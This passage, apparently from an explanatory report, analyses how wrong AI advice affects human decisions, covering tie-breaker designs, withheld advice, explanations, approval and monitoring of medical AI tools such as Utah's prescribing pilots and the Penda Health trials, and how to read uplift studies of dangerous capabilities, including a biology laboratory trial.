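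When the AI was right, the evaluative assistant did 4.7 points worse. This difference could be chance, but Sekwenz and colleagues also tested whether the two assistants were equivalent to within 5 points and could not show that they were. The data are consistent with anything from a loss of about 13 points to a gain of about 3.5. This matters because an assistant in ordinary use is usually right much more than half the time. If the error share in use is e, switching to the evaluative version changes accuracy by

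e × 28 − (1 − e) × 4.7

which is positive only if the assistant is wrong on more than about one case in seven. If it is wrong on 5% of cases, the switch would lower accuracy by about 3 points, as well as taking people longer. It could still be worthwhile if induced errors are especially serious, or if the software can use arguments only on cases where it is unsure.

The better choices of provision did not lead to milder action. When the AI had suggested an overly broad provision, 91.7% of participants with the evaluative assistant chose a severe response such as removing the post, compared with 81.5% of those who got a recommendation. That difference could also be due to chance, but there is no sign in it that the redesign reduced over-removal. Sekwenz and colleagues compared accuracy only between the two assistants, so the 74% doesn't show whether people still did worse with wrong arguments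 than they would have alone.

### Independent judgements and a tie-breaker

The hybrid confirmation tree prevents AI advice from swaying people by never showing it to them. A person and an AI each decide independently, and if they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie. Berger and colleagues compared this method with ordinary AI advice in the same ten datasets they used to calculate acceptance rates. The tree was more accurate in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

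| Change in accuracy with the tree | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with AI advice | +10.4 points | −11.9 points |
| Compared with people alone | +15.9 points | −17.2 points |

Subtracting one row from the other shows that ordinary advice raised accuracy by about 5.5 points where the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 where it was wrong. The tree roughly tripled both effects. Its overall accuracy was still higher because the AI was right on 77% of cases. An evaluator who chose the tree to reduce harm where the AI was wrong would have increased that harm.

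This is because people tend to struggle with the same cases as the AI. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, the tie-breaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. People given ordinary advice rejected the wrong answer 80% of the time, because they generally resisted advice that contradicted them.

The result would be different for an assistant whose advice is very persuasive. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and two equally skilled people each have a probability q of being right on a given kind of case. If their errors are independent, the tree is right on a misleading case only when both are right, which has probability q². Where the AI is right, the tree fails only when both people are wrong. For the invented assistant, this gives:

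| Arrangement | Accuracy, AI right | Accuracy, AI wrong | Accuracy, all cases | Human decisions per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 75% | 65% | 73.5% | 1,000 |
| Person with advice | 92% | 35% | 83.45% | 1,000 |
| Confirmation tree | 93.75% | 42.25% | 86.0% | 1,310 |

Here the tree does better than advice on both kinds of case. Its loss on misleading cases is q − q², which is never more than 25 points and is smaller if the two people tend to make the same mistakes. The loss from advice can be larger. A hospital that measures a loss from advice of more than 25 points in its trial should seriously consider the tree, but one that measures a loss of 5 points will probably do worse on misleading cases if it adopts the tree.

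This approach takes a second person's time, because between 22% and 49% of cases in the ten datasets needed a tie-breaker. The second person's skill also matters. The least accurate third of people gained 17 points compared with AI advice when paired with someone from the most accurate third, but lost 1 point when paired with someone from their own third. Berger and colleagues suggest using senior staff as tie-breakers, since they would see only the disputed cases.

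However, Berger and colleagues constructed these results by pairing decisions that people had made alone, so nobody in the studies worked in a confirmation tree. A real tie-breaker would know that a colleague and an AI had disagreed, and might decide differently. The tree also uses more human labour than the advice does, so part of the gain may come from having a second person. A trial should include a third arrangement in which people receive advice and a colleague reviews some of their decisions, using the same total time.

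### Withholding advice

Software that can detect when it is likely to be wrong can withhold advice in those cases. The invented assistant's advice raises accuracy by 17 points when it is right and lowers it by 30 when it is wrong. Withholding advice therefore reduces total errors only if the assistant is wrong on more than 36% of the cases withheld, the same break-even point as for its average effect. Suppose it withholds advice on 100 of its 150 misleading cases and, by mistake, on 85 of the other 850. It is wrong on 54% of these 185 cases, which is above the break-even point. People make about 30 fewer errors without the bad advice and about 14 more without the good advice, a net reduction of nearly 16 per 1,000 cases.

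The calculation assumes that people who get no advice on a case do as well as they would with no assistant at all. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians from nine US states, who decided how to treat hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. An AI estimated the likelihood of each of three common causes (pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease), which can occur in any combination. The clinicians first worked through three cases without the AI. For the next six, half of them saw every prediction, and the others saw a message that the model deferred to them in place of each wrong prediction.

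| Decisions on the conditions the AI got wrong | Accuracy | Treated a condition the patient didn't have | Failed to treat a condition the patient had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Wrong prediction shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Prediction withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the wrong predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its usual level but did not reduce missed treatment, which stayed 11 points higher than when clinicians worked alone. For these patients, a missed treatment may be the more dangerous error. Clinicians may have assumed that a condition was absent when no prediction was shown, even though they had to confirm beforehand that a missing prediction did not mean this. Or the predictions shown for other conditions may have distracted them. Missed treatment rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by only 2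 among those who had, which suggests that training might help. But the experienced users were also more likely to be physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference.

The 7-point gap in overall accuracy between working alone and having predictions withheld was not statistically significant. If the gap is real and applies to the invented assistant, people would make about 13 more errors on the 185 cases without advice, which would cancel most of the 16-error benefit. Jabbour and colleagues also used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions the clinicians' software withheld, an advantage no real product has. The software hid every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the predictions it hid were right.

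Withholding some advice can also change how people treat the rest. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026), 455 people made eight decisions about personal finance. Some got advice on all eight, while others got none on two chosen at random from the first six. On the last two decisions, where everyone got advice, people who considered themselves knowledgeable accepted it 53.3% of the time if some had been withheld earlier, compared with 38.2% if none had. Among everyone else, the rates were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

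All the advice in that experiment was sound, so greater acceptance was an improvement. A real system will fail to withhold some of its bad advice. If selective advice makes experts more receptive in general, they may follow more of that bad advice. A study of only the withheld cases would not detect this.

### Why explanations are not a dependable fix

The most obvious change is to have the assistant explain its advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people corrected wrong advice no more often with explanations (37.7%) than without them (40.0%).

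Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found something similar with 320 people who predicted whether students would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a threshold. Explanations written by a language model led people to follow its predictions more often, whether right or wrong, and did not significantly improve people's accuracy. In signal detection terms, the explanations made people more willing to take advice but no better at judging it. Annotations did not protect the nurses from misleading predictions either.

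*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* describes two experiments in which the AI was wrong on four questions out of ten. On logic questions from a law-school admission test, people who saw the AI's explanation correctly answered 47.5% of the questions the AI got wrong, compared with 27.5% for people who saw only its answer. On visual puzzles, people who saw explanations correctly answered 16.2% of the questions the AI got wrong, the lowest of any format, and people who saw the AI's probability for each answer did best, at 37.5%. Each format had only 20 participants, and the differences on the puzzles were not quite statistically significant.

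A likely reason for the contrast is that readers can check a verbal argument against the text of a logic question more easily than they can verify a description of a visual pattern. The explanations also came from different models, which may account for some of the contrast. An evaluator can't assume that an explanation will help on a new task. Users' impressions aren't a reliable test either, because in an earlier experiment with the same kind of puzzle, explanations made people more confident but no more accurate.

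### Retesting on fresh cases

Retesting a redesigned tool only on the cases that caused trouble can make the redesign look better than it is, because some of those cases looked bad partly by chance. Suppose ten people each decide the same 20 cases with an assistant, and the true error rate is 40% on every case. The five cases with the most errors will have an average error rate of nearly 60%. If the team retests only those five with a redesign that changes nothing, the error rate will fall to about 40%, and the redesign will seem to have removed a third of the errors. The problem is worse if the team also used those cases to set a threshold or write the new arguments, because the tool may then work only on them. Recruiting new participants prevents people from remembering the answers, but it doesn't solve either problem.

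The retest should randomly assign people to the old version, the new version or no assistance, and include cases on which the advice is right. Otherwise it could not detect a drawback like the one the evaluative assistant may have. It should also count different kinds of error separately, since overall accuracy would not have shown that clinicians were missing treatments. If the redesign changes which cases get advice, researchers should classify cases by what the original assistant would have advised, so they compare the same cases under every version.

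Comparing the two versions may take more data than the first study had. Researchers need about 375 independent decisions on misleading cases with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy on those cases from 35% to 45%. The 150 decisions in the model table would not be enough.

Teams usually test more than one redesign, and, as with subgroups, each extra test makes a false positive more likely. After five useless changes, the chance that at least one appears to help is 23%. A team can compare versions on one set of cases, but should keep another set unused until it has chosen a single version to test.

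## Approving, restricting and monitoring a deployment

Once a team has tested its chosen version on fresh cases, someone has to decide who may use it and for what. For the invented assistant, the trial shows a gain of 17 points where the advice is right and a loss of 30 points where it is wrong. A sample of real cases shows that the advice is wrong in 15% of them. The decision also depends on how bad an error caused by the assistant is compared with one left uncorrected, which no trial can measure.

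### Two break-even points

In every 1,000 cases, the assistant removes 144.5 errors where its advice is right and adds 45 where it is wrong. Its break-even ratio is therefore

144.5 / 45 ≈ 3.2

The tool does net harm only if an induced error is more than 3.2 times as bad as an uncorrected one. A hospital can apply this threshold without agreeing on an exact ratio. If nobody there thinks an induced error is more than twice as bad, the tool passes. If the errors it induces are mostly missed cancers and the errors it corrects are mostly false alarms, many doctors would put the ratio well above three, and the hospital should refuse or restrict the tool.

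The ratio of 3.2 corrected errors to each induced one is the most favourable the data allow, because it treats the 45 added errors as the only induced ones. The bounds on the fraction harmed allow from 45 to 165.5 induced errors per 1,000 cases, and corrected errors exceed induced ones by 99.5 throughout that range. At the upper bound, the ratio falls to 265/165.5, or 1.6. A hospital that gives an induced error twice the weight of a corrected one therefore can't tell from this trial whether to accept the tool, and would need a trial with an answer-first group.

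The other break-even point is the share of wrong advice at which the average benefit disappears:

G / (G + L) = 0.17 / 0.47 ≈ 36%

This helps a hospital that is willing to count all errors equally but doesn't know how often the assistant will be wrong on its own patients. If the assistant is wrong on about 15% of cases in a local sample, that share could rise a lot before people did worse on average with the assistant than without it. In a clinic where it is wrong on 40% of cases, the hospital should expect people to do worse on average with it.

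A hospital that gives induced errors a weight of w can combine the two calculations. If all the induced errors are on misleading cases and all the corrected errors are on other cases, the highest acceptable share of wrong advice is G / (G + w × L).

| Weight on an induced error | Highest acceptable share of wrong advice |
|---|---|
| 1 | 36% |
| 2 | 22% |
| 3 | 16% |
| 5 | 10% |
| 10 | 5% |

At a weight of 3, the assistant passes by one percentage point. That margin is much smaller than the uncertainty in a local sample of 200 cases, which could estimate a true share of 15% as anything from about 10% to 20%. Like any reweighting, the table also depends on G and L staying the same when the share changes.

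### When the institution takes the blame

In *When is using AI the rational choice?*, Lehner and Yeo (2025) also consider the harm to a hospital when a review finds that AI caused a mistake, which a trial wouldn't record. They work at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government. Their example is a group of patients whose images radiologists could read with or without AI. A fifth of the patients have cancer. All the numbers are illustrative.

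| Result | Patients per 1,000 | Value of the outcome | Chance of discovering the AI's role | Extra value if discovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found either way | 135 | 2 | | |
| Cancer found only with AI | 25 | 2 | 1% | +5 |
| Cancer missed only with AI | 10 | −10 | 80% | −30 |
| Cancer missed either way | 30 | −10 | | |
| False alarm either way | 90 | −1 | | |
| False alarm only with AI | 70 | −1 | 10% | −2 |
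| Healthy patient cleared only with AI | 90 | 1 | 1% | +5 |
| Healthy patient cleared either way | 550 | 1 | | |

Without AI, the radiologists find 145 of the 200 cancers and raise 180 false alarms, for an average value of 0.18 per patient. With AI, they find 160 cancers and raise 160 false alarms, and the average rises to 0.40. On these figures, the tool is clearly worth having.

Lehner and Yeo then multiply each extra value by the chance that someone discovers the AI's role and by the share of patients it applies to. The total is −0.248, of which −0.24 comes from the 10 cancers that radiologists missed only because of the AI. Reviewers usually investigate a missed cancer but rarely check whether software helped with a correct diagnosis. The hospital's expected utility falls from 0.40 to about 0.15, below the 0.18 it would have had without AI. Lehner and Yeo conclude that the hospital would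 be wise to avoid the tool, even though patients have better results with it.

Lehner and Yeo's real example is Cruise, General Motors' self-driving taxi company. In September 2023, a report found that Cruise's cars in San Francisco were at fault in 94% fewer accidents than human-driven ride-hail taxis. About a week later, a human driver hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped and then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet and injuring her critically. California suspended Cruise's permits, General Motors took the cars off the road everywhere, and about a year later it stopped funding the business. Lehner and Yeo point out that nothing in the accident contradicted the safety statistics. People reacted to it because a human driver would presumably not have dragged her.

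The accident alone may not have ended Cruise's business. When California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permits, it also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. A regulator can reasonably stop a company it doesn't trust, however good the company's accident record is.

The argument is a convincing explanation of why institutions turn down useful tools, but a weak justification for doing so. The penalty in this calculation measures how much blame the hospital will face, which depends on whether anyone discovers the errors. Suppose the hospital investigates missed cancers less often, so that reviewers discover 40% of the AI-caused ones instead of 80%. Its expected utility with AI rises to about 0.27, and the tool becomes worth adopting, although the same patients live and die. Someone who believes that induced errors are morally worse, as Richens and colleagues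 do, has to count the undiscovered ones as well.

If the hospital refuses the tool to protect itself, its radiologists miss 15 more cancers and raise 20 more false alarms per 1,000 patients than they would with it. These errors harm patients, who mostly never learn of them. Even the 0.40 reflects more than patients' welfare, because Lehner and Yeo based the value of a missed cancer partly on what lawsuits and insurance cost the hospital.

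A patient could accept one version of the argument. If a scandal would lead a hospital to abandon a good tool, future patients would lose its benefits, so it may be worth adopting the tool in a form that is less likely to cause the scandal. Lehner and Yeo mostly use their model for this. The result also depends on the numbers they chose. They set the penalty for a discovered miss at 30, but the hospital should adopt the tool if the penalty is below about 26.5. The hospital could also publicise the cancers that AI helped to find. If reviewers discovered 80% of those, its utility would be 0.25, even with the full penalty.

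### What regulators ask for

A regulator doesn't fear blame in quite the same way as the hospital, and could insist on seeing the errors before anyone is hurt. In the United States, the FDA has guidance on clinical studies of software that helps doctors find disease in medical images. It recommends reader studies, in which several doctors read many cases with and without the software, and breaking down the results by features such as the size and type of the abnormality. The guidance lets companies add extra cases of disease and cases that doctors find difficult, but the difficult cases aren't necessarily the ones the software gets wrong.

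Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 covers AI devices more generally. It recommends reporting performance for groups defined by characteristics such as age, sex, race and ethnicity, and testing the doctor and the software together where a doctor acts on the output. These recommendations don't apply to some assistants, because since 2016 US law has exempted certain software that makes recommendations to doctors, provided the doctors can independently review the reasons for its advice. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images.

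The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to be appropriately accurate. Companies must state the system's accuracy in the instructions and, where appropriate, how it performs for particular groups. They must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, overrule it and stop it, and must help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These duties did not yet apply to medical devices in December 2026.

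None of these rules explicitly requires measuring how people perform on misleading cases. The AI Act's accuracy requirement applies to the system, so a company could meet it without measuring how doctors perform when they receive wrong advice. The Act's oversight duty comes closer because it addresses awareness of automation bias, but a company can make people aware of the bias without measuring it. Training also did not protect the physicians in the ChatGPT trial from planted errors.

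The FDA could easily fix this by asking for the missing row of the results table, because a company that runs a reader study already knows the correct answer to each case and what the software marked.

### Between yes and no

A decision-maker who is unsure about a tool can approve it for only some uses or some people. When the trial has identified a group that does worse with the tool, the simplest restriction is to exclude that group, as the FDA did with the drug prasugrel.

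Restricting what the software may decide can also remove the worst errors. Lehner and Yeo simulated several ways of dividing work between AI and radiologists. In one, the AI settled every case where it was confident that cancer was present or absent, and radiologists read the rest without AI. This raised the average value for patients by up to 0.078, but the AI missed enough cancers to make the hospital worse off. In another, the AI could settle a case only when it was confident that cancer was present. The gain fell by about 15%, to 0.066, but the expected cost of blame fell to roughly zero because the AI could no longer clear a patient on its own.

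When the simulated radiologists also read the AI's advice and explanations on the remaining cases, patients gained more, but some of the AI-caused misses came back. Lehner and Yeo chose all 42 of the simulation's settings, so a hospital shouldn't rely on these exact figures. But the simulation does show that a hospital may be able to avoid most of the errors it fears without giving up most of the benefit.

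### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah lets companies test AI services under agreements that waive some of its rules. In 2026 it used them for two pilots in which software prescribes drugs. Since January, the service Doctronic has charged $4 to renew existing prescriptions for drugs on a list of about 190. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* rules out new prescriptions, controlled or addictive drugs and changes to treatment. In October, Nolla Health began a pilot in which AI can start a treatment, but only for adults with mild to moderate acne. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that prescriptions for any drug that isn't applied to the skin go to a clinician.

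These pilots differ from most of the studies above because the software makes the decision and a physician checks it. An induced error is now a wrong prescription that the patient's usual doctor would not have written. Nolla's checks become lighter in stages, which ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes from the company's announcement:

| Stage | Patients | Physicians' review | Minimum length |
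|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription beforehand | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | No limit stated | One physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect | |

To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

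If the physicians find nothing wrong with any of the 100 prescriptions in the first stage, the true rate of bad prescriptions could still be as high as 3% by the rule of three, or 300 for every 10,000 patients. Many of the 100 will also have been easy. If one patient in 20 has a reason not to use the usual drug, the stage includes only about five such patients. Software that handled all five correctly could still fail with up to 45% of patients like them.

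Requiring no serious adverse events is an even weaker test at this stage, because two physicians stop bad prescriptions before anyone uses them. The test mostly measures how well the physicians do their job. Even without their review, software that seriously harmed one patient in 100 would have a 37% chance of causing no serious harm in the first 100 patients.

The agreement target is more informative, but 100 patients is a small sample for that too. Software whose true rate of agreement was 92% would pass about 18% of the time, and software exactly at the target would fail about 38% of the time. The agreement rate also counts a physician who would have chosen a slightly different cream the same as one who noticed a dangerous mistake. The state should ask for the number of disagreements at each level of severity and set a separate limit for the serious ones.

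In the third stage, the software may make mistakes that nobody reviews. If 10 of 1,000 prescriptions a month are wrong, a 10% sample will include one of the errors on average, and in about one month in three it will include none. Reviewing every side effect will catch some of the errors outside the sample, but a treatment that does too little will go unnoticed unless the patient complains or the weekly check-in picks it up.

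Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes Doctronic's plan, in which physicians review the first 250 renewal requests in each group of drugs before the renewals go out, and the next 1,000 afterwards. If they find no errors in the first 250, the 95% upper confidence limit on that group's error rate is about 1.2%, falling to about 0.24% if they find none in all 1,250. Reviewing each group separately matters because the software could be safe with cholesterol drugs but unsafe with diabetes drugs.

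Utah's contract with Doctronic, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), also requires separate monthly agreement rates for accepted and denied requests. Separating them is useful because a wrongly accepted renewal can injure someone directly, while a wrongly denied one delays treatment. The state can end the pilot at any time and for any reason under the contract.

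ICT&health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports that physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's renewal decisions, rising to 97% after a second physician's review. If the second physician reviewed only the disagreements, the review could raise the figure but not lower it. Reviewing the agreements too might have turned some of them into disagreements. According to the article, physicians judged 69% of the AI's referrals to doctors appropriate, the rest reflected deliberate caution, and nobody had reported a safety incident linked to the AI.

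That caution limits the benefit. Nonalgorithmic, citing data that journalists obtained from the state, reports that the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 refill requests from January to September, or about a quarter. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Neither pilot has a comparison group, so we can't tell from agreement rates whether patients end up better or worse off than with an ordinary refill. Even if the software is slightly worse than a doctor, it may greatly help someone who would otherwise have run out of blood-pressure tablets.

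Doctors have objected to how the state reached its decision. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that none of the five specialists who oversee the Doctronic pilot is a doctor, and that the head of the medical licensing board learned of the pilot from the news. The board wrote to the state in the spring, urging it to halt the pilot because of the risk of side effects and drug interactions. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. State officials told KSL that they had included members of the board for the acne pilot.

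Utah has also left the companies exposed to lawsuits. Its contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm that its AI's output causes. This gives Nolla a reason to prevent errors, but also to send too many patients to a clinician, since it may be liable for a bad prescription and is unlikely to be liable for a delayed one.

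### The Penda Health studies

The most informative evidence on a language model in everyday care comes from Penda Health, a private network of clinics in Nairobi. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care. An assistant called AI Consult reads the officers' notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with red for a serious concern. Clinicians had to ask an earlier version for help, and Thitu (2025) reports in *How Penda Health Leverages AI to Enhance Clinical Safety* that few did, because asking interrupted their work.

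*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers about 40,000 visits. Clinicians with the AI assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without it. These average gains are large, but reviewers judged the care from the records, and better notes can make the same care look better.

In a later randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, an assistant that ran on GPT-4o. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that led to a return visit, a need for emergency care, and a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients whose clinical officers had the assistant and 2.0% of the 4,654 whose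 officers did not.

After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the assistant, with a confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reverses the direction of the raw difference. The groups were very unevenly spread across clinics, with one clinic having 1,088 patients with the assistant and 401 without it, so the reversal is reasonable here, though it would be suspicious in some trials. The adjusted result is consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so if the assistant helped patients, it probably didn't help many of them within two weeks.

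Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits rated the diagnoses and treatment plans better with the assistant. The trial therefore reproduced the earlier study's improvement in the records, but it did not show a clear improvement in patients' health. It could have missed a modest improvement in health, because the researchers designed it to detect a halving of the failure rate.

In the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, staff checked for harm by telephoning patients after 3 and 14 days, without knowing which group they were in. An independent safety board reviewed the results after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend stopping the trial. There were 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and reviewers attributed none of them to the assistant. But reviewers would find it difficult to recognise a death that would not have happened without the assistant's advice. Comparing the groups avoids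 that problem, but the estimate was imprecise, and the odds of death or hospitalisation with the assistant could have been anywhere from 70% lower to 94% higher.

Six family physicians also examined 1,000 of the assistant's red alerts. They rated 918 as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 as neutral, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Those 42 alerts are the closest the trial comes to a set of misleading cases, but they are too few to estimate precisely how often clinicians follow bad advice. If clinicians followed half of them, the confidence interval would run from about 35% to 65%.

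The clinicians also ignored a lot of good advice. They fully followed 195 of the 1,000 alerts, partly followed 573 and rejected 232, and the panel considered their response justified in only 284 cases. Since most of the alerts were sound, relying on them too little was probably a more common problem than relying on them too much.

A review of red alerts can't detect cases where the assistant misleads a clinician by showing green when the treatment is wrong. After a green signal, a clinician may skip a dose check they had planned. Agweyu and colleagues plan to release the clinicians' notes, the assistant's output and the experts' ratings for the 2,000 reviewed visits. Other researchers could use them to find visits with a green signal and a serious mistake. They could also run the same model on notes from the control group, then compare the two groups on visits where the model misses a problem.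 Advice may have changed what clinicians wrote, so the researchers would need to use notes written before any advice appeared.

The abstract states that the assistance was safe. The discussion says more carefully that a trial of this size couldn't detect rare harms, and that finding no difference doesn't establish equal safety. The discussion's description is better, because detecting modest differences in rare events such as death and hospitalisation would have taken more than 100,000 patients. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no role in the trial. No device regulator reviewed the evidence, because Kenya's regulator decided that the product was outside its remit.

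### Measuring again after release

Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for one point in time, because performance depends on the model version. A newer version will usually be wrong less often, but the average effect can hide a change for the worse. Suppose an update to the invented assistant reduces its share of wrong advice from 15% to 10%, but the remaining mistakes become more convincing and L rises from 30 points to 50. The average gain rises slightly, from 9.95 points to 10.3, but the errors added on misleading cases also rise, from 45 per 1,000 to 50, and the break-even ratio falls from 3.2 to about 3.1. A hospital that checked only the model's accuracy would conclude that the update had made the tool safer.

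New users can change the results even if the software stays the same. In the mammogram experiment with planted errors, wrong suggestions misled inexperienced radiologists much more than experienced ones. A hospital that tests an assistant on senior staff and then gives it to trainees should therefore expect wrong suggestions to reduce accuracy more than they did in the test. With a chatbot, new users may also ask worse questions and get wrong advice more often.

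Long use of an assistant can also erode the skills of the people who took part in the original trial. Suppose that after two years, their unaided accuracy on misleading cases has fallen from 65% to 50%, while their accuracy with advice is still 35%. A new trial would show a loss of 15 points instead of 30, and the assistant would seem half as harmful, although people make as many mistakes with it as before. Evaluators should therefore compare new results with the original unaided accuracy as well as the current one.

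The share of wrong advice is the easiest quantity to monitor, because a hospital can check a random sample of cases without changing anyone's work. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 15% to 20%, the hospital needs to check about 430 cases. Nolla's third stage would produce a sample of 100 cases from 1,000 patients. At 100 cases a month, checking 430 takes more than four months.

To monitor G and L, a hospital needs some decisions made without the tool. It could ask doctors to answer before seeing the advice on a small random share of cases, or switch the assistant off on randomly chosen days. It should do this after every major update and whenever a new group of staff starts using the tool. The company can't easily do this itself, because it rarely sees what the doctor finally decided or whether the decision was right. The FDA lets companies agree with it in advance on which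 changes they may make to a device and how they will test them, and those tests could measure how people perform on misleading cases.

A hospital should write its stopping rule before release, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad month. For the invented assistant, it might suspend use if the share of wrong advice is clearly above 22%, the limit for a weight of 2, or after any serious error of a kind listed beforehand. The rule needs to define "clearly", because repeated checks produce false alarms, just as repeated subgroup tests do. If each monthly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. The hospital can use a stricter threshold for each check, or check more cases after a first alarm before suspending the tool. After a serious error, it should suspend the tool first and investigate afterwards, as long as staff can still do the work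 without it. The hospital can test whether they can on the randomly chosen days without the assistant.

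## Reading uplift studies of dangerous capabilities

When researchers ask whether an AI system could help someone make a weapon, the user's success is the harm, so correct advice increases harm and wrong advice reduces it by wasting the user's time and materials. The earlier formula, p × G − (1 − p) × L, still gives the average effect, but G and L now refer to the user's chance of success, so a positive result means more harm. A result near zero can mean that the system offers little help, or that its mistakes cancel out a lot of useful help.

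Those two explanations imply very different things about the next model. With the invented assistant's figures (G = 17 points, L = 30), uplift is zero if the assistant is wrong on 36% of cases. If a new version is wrong on only 10%, uplift rises to 12 points, even though its right answers are no more useful than before.

The average is also less useful for measuring dangerous capabilities. A hospital benefits from many small improvements, but a weapon that almost works usually harms nobody, so the evaluator mainly needs to know how many people can make one that works. Suppose 100 people write plans, experts score the plans from 0 to 100, and only a plan that scores at least 90 would work. Without AI assistance, everyone would score 40.

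| Effect of the AI system | Average score | People who reach 90 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0 |
| Everyone gains 20 points | 60 | 0 |
| Three people gain 55 points and the other 97 lose about 1.7 each | 40 | 3 |

The third row is the only one in which anyone becomes capable of the attack, yet in a report it would look harmless and the second row would look alarming.

Something similar happens when a project has several stages. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, model the chance of overall success as the product of the chances at each stage, given success at the earlier ones:

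P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

If a task has four stages with success chances of 60%, 60%, 10% and 10%, 0.36% of people complete all four. If AI raises the two easy stages to 90%, the average across stages rises by 15 percentage points and overall success rises to 0.81%. If AI instead raises one of the hard stages from 10% to 40%, the average rises by only 7.5 points, but overall success rises to 1.44%. Anterola and colleagues think that language models have mostly helped with stages where people lack information, while physical work and practical skill still stop most people. They expect these barriers to weaken as laboratory work becomes more automated.

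### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of uplift in a real laboratory, run by Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts. The 153 participants had almost no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked four hours a day on five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants were randomly assigned to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not language models, and the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

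The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed all three. The risk ratio, the first rate divided by the second, was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

On four of the five separate tasks, more people succeeded with AI than without it, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (p = 0.059 in a one-sided test for a benefit). People with AI reached that goal about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of people completed the step with AI than without it. AI seems to have helped people start and get further, but not to have helped more of them finish.

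Because so few people finished, the researchers then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model they had not planned before the trial. They estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helped at 86%. But the model's estimates for tasks that hardly anyone completed rely on data from tasks that many people completed, and the 1.42 figure describes a single typical task. The result is better evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025 than for a gain of 42%.

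Wrong advice was part of the reason for the weak result. On one of the core tasks, the models often recommended the wrong materials. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than people without it, but their requests were correct about as often. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. It is unknown how many people failed for this reason. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, says that finding the wrong advice in hundreds of pages of material is a problem for future studies. Better models could change the result quickly if bad answers caused most of the failures, but they would help less if people failed because they lacked manual skill.

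The researchers also checked whether AI helped some people more than others. They found no difference by reasoning ability, biology experience or previous use of language models. However, they could test this only on the cell-growing task, because too few people completed the harder ones. Such comparisons also need far more data than a trial's main result, and everyone in this trial was a novice. The finding is therefore weak evidence about whether a skilled minority might benefit much more.

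### What the trial could not detect

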